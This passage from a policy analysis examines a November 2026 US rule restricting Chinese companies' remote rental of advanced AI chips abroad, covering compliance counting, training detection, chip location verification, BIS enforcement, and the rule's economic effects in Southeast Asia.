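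Companies may also delete their logs before anyone asks for them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google says its standard period is 90 days. Those periods are for services that sell the use of AI models, and a company that rents out whole servers may keep its records for a different length of time. Training a large model takes months, so an investigator who arrived after its release would find little in a 90-day log about how the training began.

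*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud providers to log all use under verified identities, refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users, and open their records to regulators. For rentals in Thailand, the Thai government would probably have to impose these rules, or BIS would have to make them a condition of a chip license.

The customer's data, code and models are the most revealing evidence and the hardest to get. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not disclose customers' content unless the law requires it, and they try to refer anyone who requests it to the customer, as *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) describes. If the customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the operator may have nothing readable to disclose.

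*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that critics have called know-your-customer checks for cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. It also questions whether monitoring customers' content on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. The second objection is strong, but it matters less for the November rule because an operator can apply the threshold without reading the customer's files. The operator needs to know only who owns the customer and how many chips are involved.

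### Adding up TPP for each customer

The aggregate TPP of a tenant with its own cluster is easy to work out. In a shared cloud, the operator has to use the log that assigns machines to customers, and the total changes through the day. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing uses GB300s at two linked sites, with each AI chip counting for 60,000 TPP:

| Time | Chips in Bangkok | Chips in Johor | Total | Aggregate TPP |
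|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 120 | 60 | 180 | 10.8 million |
| Noon | 90 | 130 | 220 | 13.2 million |
| 6 p.m. | 40 | 150 | 190 | 11.4 million |

The combined total for both sites exceeds the 12 million threshold only at noon. Neither site ever exceeds it alone, and the average of the three readings is 11.8 million. Adding each site's busiest reading would give 270 chips, or 16.2 million TPP, which is more than the laboratory ever used at one time. The operator therefore needs simultaneous readings from every linked site, and must avoid counting a job twice while its software moves the job between sites.

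The threshold may apply to the number of chips a customer can use rather than the number it does use. Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying when "access exceeds" the threshold, which suggests that a customer entitled to 250 chips could be over it on a day when it uses 180. An operator can also split one H100 among as many as seven customers, and would have to decide whether to count all of the chip's TPP for each customer or only that customer's share.

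The operator also has to combine accounts that belong to the same parent company. Two subsidiaries with 120 chips each might not raise concern separately, but if Tencent owns both, the operator has to count all 240 chips together. An error in the ownership check therefore makes the TPP total wrong.

Researchers have proposed similar counts for other purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes Egan and Heim's suggestion that providers track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. An operator could adapt this to TPP with a warning at, say, 80% of the limit, or 160 of the GB300's AI chips.

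Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the total work each customer has done:

Operations performed = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. An operator that can't measure utilization has to estimate it, and assuming 60% instead of 20% would triple the result. The TPP threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on utilization.

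None of these counts shows what the customer rents elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that apparently separate customers may be working together. Sharing customer information would give BIS a much better idea of how much Chinese companies rent in total. It would not necessarily reveal violations, since several rentals that are each below the threshold may all be lawful.

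### Telling training from other work

An operator can learn something about a customer's work without reading the customer's files, by tracking how many chips it uses and how their activity changes over time. A large training run keeps many chips busy near their peak speed for long periods, and the chips exchange results in recognizable patterns, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Answering users' questions (inference) usually produces a less regular load. Numerical precision is a less reliable sign, because some developers train large models at 8 bits, a precision also used for inference.

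Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether electric current can reveal the type of computing work. They used a current-sensing probe to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even though it had not seen the tested models before. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's weights.

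This is a good result for such short recordings, but an error rate of 3% would still mean 300 mistakes in 10,000 jobs. The result also comes from undisguised programs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that researchers had not systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Later work has begun to do so. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training programs altered to look like inference, and 59 of the 93 training workloads in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) are disguised.

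The telemetry paper uses readings that software can collect from the chips without slowing them down. An earlier method it cites identified inference with 87–93% accuracy but had an overhead of at least 1,200%, so no operator could run it continuously on a customer's machines. However, whoever controls the machine can falsify software readings, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp measured current from outside the chip.

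An outside investigator might have access only to the power meter for the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what such a meter would record when one large training run shares the building with many smaller ones. The smaller runs' power use rises and falls at frequencies similar to the large run's, so they can obscure it. Meter data from a building with a single tenant would be easier to interpret than data from a shared cloud.

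These methods are of limited use under the November rule because it covers both training and inference. They might help when an American company has to know whether a customer is training a model for military intelligence, although a power reading can't show what the model is for. They could also expose a customer that claims to run only a small recommendation system while its chips behave like a cluster training a huge model. But companies train recommendation systems too, so the operator would still have to ask what the model does. A power reading also can't identify the customer, since a training run looks the same whether the company behind it is Malaysian or Chinese.

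### Chips that report their location

Nvidia's advanced chips contain cryptographic keys that let each chip prove its identity. Location verification combines this with a measurement of time. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a server in Singapore that gets an answer after 2 milliseconds can calculate:

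Maximum distance = 2 × 200 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometers

A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply, so a chip that replies faster could be in Johor but not in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delay can cause it.

Engineers have built a basic version of the method for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little in an industry where one order can cost billions. The method can detect diversion only after the chips are installed and connected to a network. People can also manipulate the delays or take over a trusted server, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of chips and a dense network of servers near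 high-risk countries.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In September it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, according to Asia Times. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will expire if this Congress does not pass it.

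Location verification would help BIS list the countries linked to smuggling, but would hardly help it list those where Chinese companies use chips remotely. A chip in Johor responds to a location check just as quickly whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a laboratory in Beijing.

### What BIS can check abroad

Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but that money has to cover licensing as well as enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap in resources.

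A visit is most useful if inspectors know what they should find. BIS has license applications and export filings, but these show what suppliers shipped over the years, not what is in the building now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though BIS requires them, along with reports twice a year, from data centers it has approved in advance to receive chips under a special program.

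Inspectors can check a random sample instead of examining every server. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 will include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But inspectors have to make sure the machines they see are real. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

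BIS could also ask an operator to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. Data centers replace broken chips anyway, about nine in 2,000 a year in one study of Nvidia hardware. Video inspections would save travel but are easier to fake. Independent auditors could do much of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

All of these methods are designed to find missing chips. BIS needs the operator's records to identify a remote user, and it has more leverage to get them when the operator needs new hardware. It could make a license for GB300s going to Thailand conditional on regular reports of each customer's ultimate parent and TPP, and its staff could review those reports in Washington. Shipments to Norway need no license based on the country alone, so BIS would have no routine application in which to ask for such reports.

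## What restricting rentals gains and costs

The November rule makes operators investigate their customers, and it has already delayed sales to countries that the United States wants to supply. Its supporters think these burdens are justified because a Chinese laboratory can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. Critics reply that rented chips stay outside China, where the United States can have access to them cut off, and that a ban could send customers to Chinese chipmakers.

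### The case for restriction

Supporters of restricting rentals mainly argue that it makes no sense to stop a company from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over a network. Michael Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has also warned that companies aligned with China are exploiting the gap.

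Senators from both parties took a similar line when Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. The chairman, Tim Scott, said "This cannot be tolerated" of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not come across a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Scott's view matters more than most because the House bill on remote access was still with his committee in August.

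The best evidence for supporters of restrictions is that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, renting chips has been a good substitute for owning them when training advanced models, the use that matters most to a developer.

There is less evidence about military use. Tan points out that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips for automated targeting projects, and that rented chips are good enough for training models and analyzing intelligence. Autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still need local chips. A Chinese military that relied on a data center in Malaysia could also lose access to it in a crisis, though it would keep any model it had already trained there.

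Some supporters of restrictions worry more about business. American companies have spent billions of dollars developing their models, and rented American chips could help Chinese competitors match them sooner and more cheaply. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. So far, Chinese companies' AI revenue is modest by comparison. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

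The rule also does little to limit the spread of open-weight models. A Malaysian company can download Kimi K3 and run it on its own Nvidia chips for Malaysian customers. The end-use control would not normally apply, because no Chinese company is using the computing power.

Restricting rentals could also give the US more leverage in negotiations with China. In 2025, the Trump administration suspended some newly expanded export controls, partly in exchange for continued access to Chinese rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Beijing has less reason to make concessions for permission to buy older chips while Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in Johor, so closing the rental market should make chip licenses more valuable to it. But Beijing may not want the licenses much. It has told Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, responded coolly to the offer of H200s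 and reportedly considered restricting chip imports itself.

### The case for leaving rentals open

One argument for allowing rentals is that the United States could learn a good deal about the progress of Chinese laboratories that use American clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so.

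This is a reasonable argument for letting Tencent rent from Oracle, but a weak one for letting ByteDance rent from Aolani, because the law gives US agencies much less access to a Singaporean company's records. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer foreign data centers for this reason. The November rule requires a license for both rentals, but BIS could still favor American operators when it decides which licenses to grant.

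In May, Tan also warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States. BIS has limited power over those rentals. If Chinese companies moved there, US intelligence agencies would see more of the companies' work, but the companies would regain the computing power they had lost.

Critics also say that the United States can cut off rentals only once and should wait until Chinese AI becomes more threatening, because after a cutoff Chinese companies would find other chips and the United States could no longer use the threat of one as leverage. BIS has partly answered this objection by reviewing applications case by case, which lets it tighten or relax the restriction later. Waiting also carries a risk. A laboratory that trains a model abroad can copy the weights to China long before Washington decides that Chinese AI has become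 a serious threat, and BIS could not undo that by tightening the restriction.

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of the rule reply that access mainly gives Chinese competitors time to catch up. Much depends on whether those competitors have good alternatives to American chips, and at the moment they mostly don't. Two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform roughly 55–75% below an H100, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). (ASEAN is the association of Southeast Asian countries.) Replacing one million H100s would therefore take 2.2 to 4 million of these chips. Huawei and Cambricon also have to compete with phone and car companies for production at SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer.

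The gap is also unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI computing power could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if the company can't get foreign memory chips. A ban on rentals might make Beijing invest even more in domestic chips, but Beijing was already pushing hard to develop them.

Some data centers in Southeast Asia might also switch to Chinese hardware if checking customers becomes expensive and American chips come with conditions. The region may then adopt Chinese technical standards too. Tan reports a forecast that the Southeast Asian market for housing other companies' servers will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. But Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export, so an operator that loses its Nvidia deliveries in 2026 will probably have to wait or build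 less. The risk of losing the region to Chinese suppliers is more serious for the 2030s.

Some critics doubt that individual rentals are large enough to matter. They cite INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Reports that Tencent has leased about 100,000 chips from Oracle make the example less convincing, but it still raises a good question about where to set the licensing threshold. BIS requires a license for more than 200 of the GB300's AI chips, less than a tenth of the cluster these critics consider too small. Tan suggested examining applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. That threshold would burden ordinary businesses much less, but it would let Chinese companies serve their users from many medium-sized clusters without a license.

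China could also retaliate. In 2025, its Ministry of Commerce broadly restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended some export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though US tariffs were also part of the reason. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. The two governments then suspended these measures. According to Garcia Herrero, the truce ends on January 10, 2027, more than five weeks before existing operators must have their licenses. Negotiators could therefore still trade away part of the November rule before its main deadline. Press reports through early December describe no Chinese countermeasure comparable to 2025's.

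Finally, BIS may not have enough staff to enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office has found that checks on hardware already stretch the agency. BIS plans to raise the number of its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress approves the money, according to *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). Even 65 officers would have to cover every kind of export control, so operators would still do most of the vetting.

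### How far a cut would set Chinese laboratories back

The most useful forecast comes from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It estimates how much computing power Chinese AI companies would have had if earlier trends had continued, measured in H100-equivalents. 정 gives the totals, from which the last two rows follow:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
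|---|---|---|
| All computing power | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Used remotely | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Left without remote use | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Remote share | 22% | 32% |

Other accounts of the IFP report put the 2026 share at 23% or 24%, probably because of rounding. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, also reports remote use growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. Because the figures match, both accounts seem to rely on the same forecast, so the second adds little confirmation.

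In the spring, ChinaTalk estimated the remote share at 36%, because its total is only 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies would therefore lose between a fifth and a little over a third of their computing power in 2026 if all remote access ended.

The IFP figures also allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose Chinese companies lose all their remote computing power and replace none of it. They would end 2027 with 6.0 million H100-equivalents. If their total had instead grown at a steady rate from 4.6 to 8.8 million, it would have passed 6.0 million after *t* years, where:

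4.6 × (8.8 ÷ 4.6)^t = 6.0, so t ≈ 0.41

That is about five months into 2027. By the end of that year, Chinese companies would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

The actual delay across the industry will probably be shorter. BIS may grant some licenses, small rentals and recommendation systems are exempt, and some companies will buy H200s or smuggled chips instead. Laboratories can also make their training more efficient. But the most advanced laboratories may suffer more than average, because they rely on rented Blackwell chips for training. Garcia Herrero expects training capacity to be China's main loss.

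A seven-month gap would matter more if AI systems increasingly help build their successors, since a laboratory that is ahead could then pull further ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts this possibility at the center of the debate over US technology controls.

Moonshot expects that losing access to computing power abroad would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report cited by 정. If each release needs the same amount of computing, Moonshot must get at least half of its computing power from abroad. The estimate is a little more believable because Moonshot would hardly want to tell Washington that the restriction works, though a company might exaggerate such a loss to get help from its own government.

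Reuters also reported that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was having trouble with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release in November. The rule can't have caused much of that trouble, because it took effect only on November 19 and existing customers can keep their chips until February.

DeepSeek's new limits are also weak evidence. In November, users in China reported that DeepSeek was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). DeepSeek is clearly short of computing power, but Chinese AI companies had that problem long before the rule.

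### The H200 sales

The administration restricted rentals in November, after opening a way to sell H200s to China in January. Critics had objected to such sales from the start. IFP called them a substantial departure from the administration's own strategy of denying computing power to rivals. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China in limited quantities. Huawei planned to match the H200 no earlier than the end of 2027.

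A Chinese company can ask BIS to approve the import of tens of thousands of H200s. If the same company wants to rent 758 H200s in Malaysia, the operator also needs a license. BIS decides both requests case by case, which looks odd because US officials could more easily inspect the chips in Malaysia, and the United States could press the operator to cut off the customer.

The sales could also cancel out much of the rule's effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so these chips would also provide slightly more computing power than IFP expected Chinese companies to use remotely in total at the end of 2027.

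The figure of three million chips is hypothetical, though, and unlikely, because 40 customers would each have to buy the reported limit of 75,000. Replacing the million H100-equivalents now in remote use would take 14 such customers. Beijing might not allow even that many purchases, since it wants data centers in China to use local chips. According to Asia Times, this preference is one reason Chinese companies look for Nvidia chips abroad.

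The BIS rule covers rentals of H100s and H200s as well as Blackwell chips. A defender of the administration could say that its policies follow a single principle, that China may have older chips but not the newest ones, and that rentals broke it by giving Chinese companies access to Blackwells. This would be a good defense of restricting Blackwell rentals, but it doesn't explain why the rule also covers the older chips.

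Restricting rentals makes more sense as a bargaining tool. If officials want to use H200 licenses to win concessions from Beijing, it helps to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips elsewhere. That policy is coherent, but it is as much about trade as security, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that chips on this scale are too dangerous for Chinese companies to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and thinks a compromise is more likely. Together, the H200 sales and the November rule already look like one.

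The rule also conflicts with the administration's effort to tie foreign buyers to American technology by promoting AI exports, because some of those buyers now can't get their servers.

### Nvidia's delivery halt

On November 26, the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The New York Times later reported the halt independently. Nvidia and the two manufacturers did not immediately comment.

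The halt probably adds little to the rule. Since November 19, shipments to most buyers in these countries have required a license, so few could lawfully have continued. The main exception is American companies, which don't need the country license, and it is unclear whether Nvidia stopped their orders too. Brazil is also under the new license requirement but does not appear in the reports.

The damage from the halt will depend on how long it lasts. Yicai Global calls it temporary, while the Financial Times' sources were unsure. One executive told the newspaper there was no guidance on how to apply for a license, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

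Banks have also become cautious, reportedly holding back about $500 million in loans to Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia. CNBC reported that more owners were offering used Nvidia chips for sale after BIS announced the rule. Those sales could create a new enforcement problem, since chips are easier to divert when they change hands.

DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The timing suggests a connection, although DAMAC may have had other reasons.

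### Who owns and finances the data centers

The French bank Natixis produced the often-quoted estimate that 32–63% of data center capacity in Southeast Asia is linked to China. The estimate covers capacity already operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (Low, 2026) dates the Natixis report to November 23.

Natixis gets the low end of the range, 32%, by counting the owners and tenants it knows to be Chinese. It gets the high end, 63%, by assuming that every unknown tenant is Chinese as well, which is almost certainly false. Natixis therefore could not identify the tenants of nearly a third of the region's capacity. The lower figure is more useful, but it includes Chinese-owned buildings whose tenants may not be Chinese.

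Natixis considers Malaysia and Thailand the most exposed, with more than 45% of capacity in each linked to China, compared with about 15% in Singapore. The effects may reach beyond Southeast Asia, since about a third of Chinese rental demand abroad is for other regions. Companies are already reviewing deals in Japan, and the rule could cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland, according to Garcia Herrero.

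Many of the losses would fall on investors who have no say in export policy. Companies other than the users own 84% of the region's data center capacity and financed it mainly with bank loans. Syndicated loans, which several banks make together, have raised $48 billion for these projects since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of that, or about $15 billion, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Natixis traced only $3.6 billion to projects that depend heavily on Chinese owners and tenants, but it had little data.

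Chinese banks may have more at stake than their 12% share, because they also lend to the tenants. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan that was reportedly for data centers in the region. Bridge and DayOne look especially vulnerable among the owners. Together they hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators, and their links to China are mainly through ByteDance. American private equity firms own four of the ten operators and were considering selling all four. Those sales would probably now bring lower prices.

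### Thailand's project pipeline

On November 18, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) valued Thailand's planned data centers at 750 billion baht, or about $22 billion. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site, used the same figure in December. The figure's origin is unclear. The closest official number is 715.3 billion baht, the value of the 34 data center and data hosting projects that Thailand's Board of Investment approved between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026). The press figure may be a later or rounded version of that total.

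The supposed value of the whole pipeline can't include everything, because in 2026 Thailand also approved a TikTok project that is worth more by itself, at 842 billion baht. This project may be the most exposed to the rule, depending on how many advanced AI chips TikTok planned to install and whether it would use them only for recommendations.

Approval also doesn't oblige anyone to build, and much of the money would go on land, buildings and power equipment, so the 750 billion baht is a poor measure of what Thailand could lose. The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, sorts projects into three risk groups by how much they depend on the restricted technology and how close they are to Chinese companies, which is more informative than a single total.

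In September, before the US rule existed, Thailand suspended construction on 49 data center projects, according to *Thailand pauses 49 data center projects* (Gao, 2026). Officials had found serious gaps in the planning of power, water and sites. *Thailand wants more from its data center boom* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of 166, perhaps because it includes projects at an earlier stage. Anyone measuring the rule's effect on Thai construction will have to separate it from the effect of this pause.

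### How the five governments have responded

*Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reported on November 19, the day the rule took effect, that the central bank expected only a limited effect on the country. The forecast was conditional, and the bank made it a week before news of Nvidia's halt.

Malaysia has more to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks, particularly in Johor. The Malaysian government planned to alert data centers to companies on the US blacklist. The alerts would help Washington with firms such as Megaspeed, but most Chinese tenants are not on the Entity List.

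Singapore first said it was studying the details, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the government was looking into companies that might be using Singapore's position as a trading hub to reroute advanced chips. He was talking about diversion, which Singapore has its own reasons to stop, not lawful rentals. Press reports through early December mention no formal response from Indonesia or Brazil.

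None of the five has publicly refused to cooperate, perhaps because they feel they have little choice while Nvidia remains the main supplier. But Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, notes that Southeast Asia attracted investment partly by promising to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want the data centers but have to keep Chinese companies from using them to get restricted chips. The rule makes that harder because Chinese tenants are a large part of why companies built the data centers in Malaysia and Thailand. More restrictions may follow, since members of Congress were trying in November to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.
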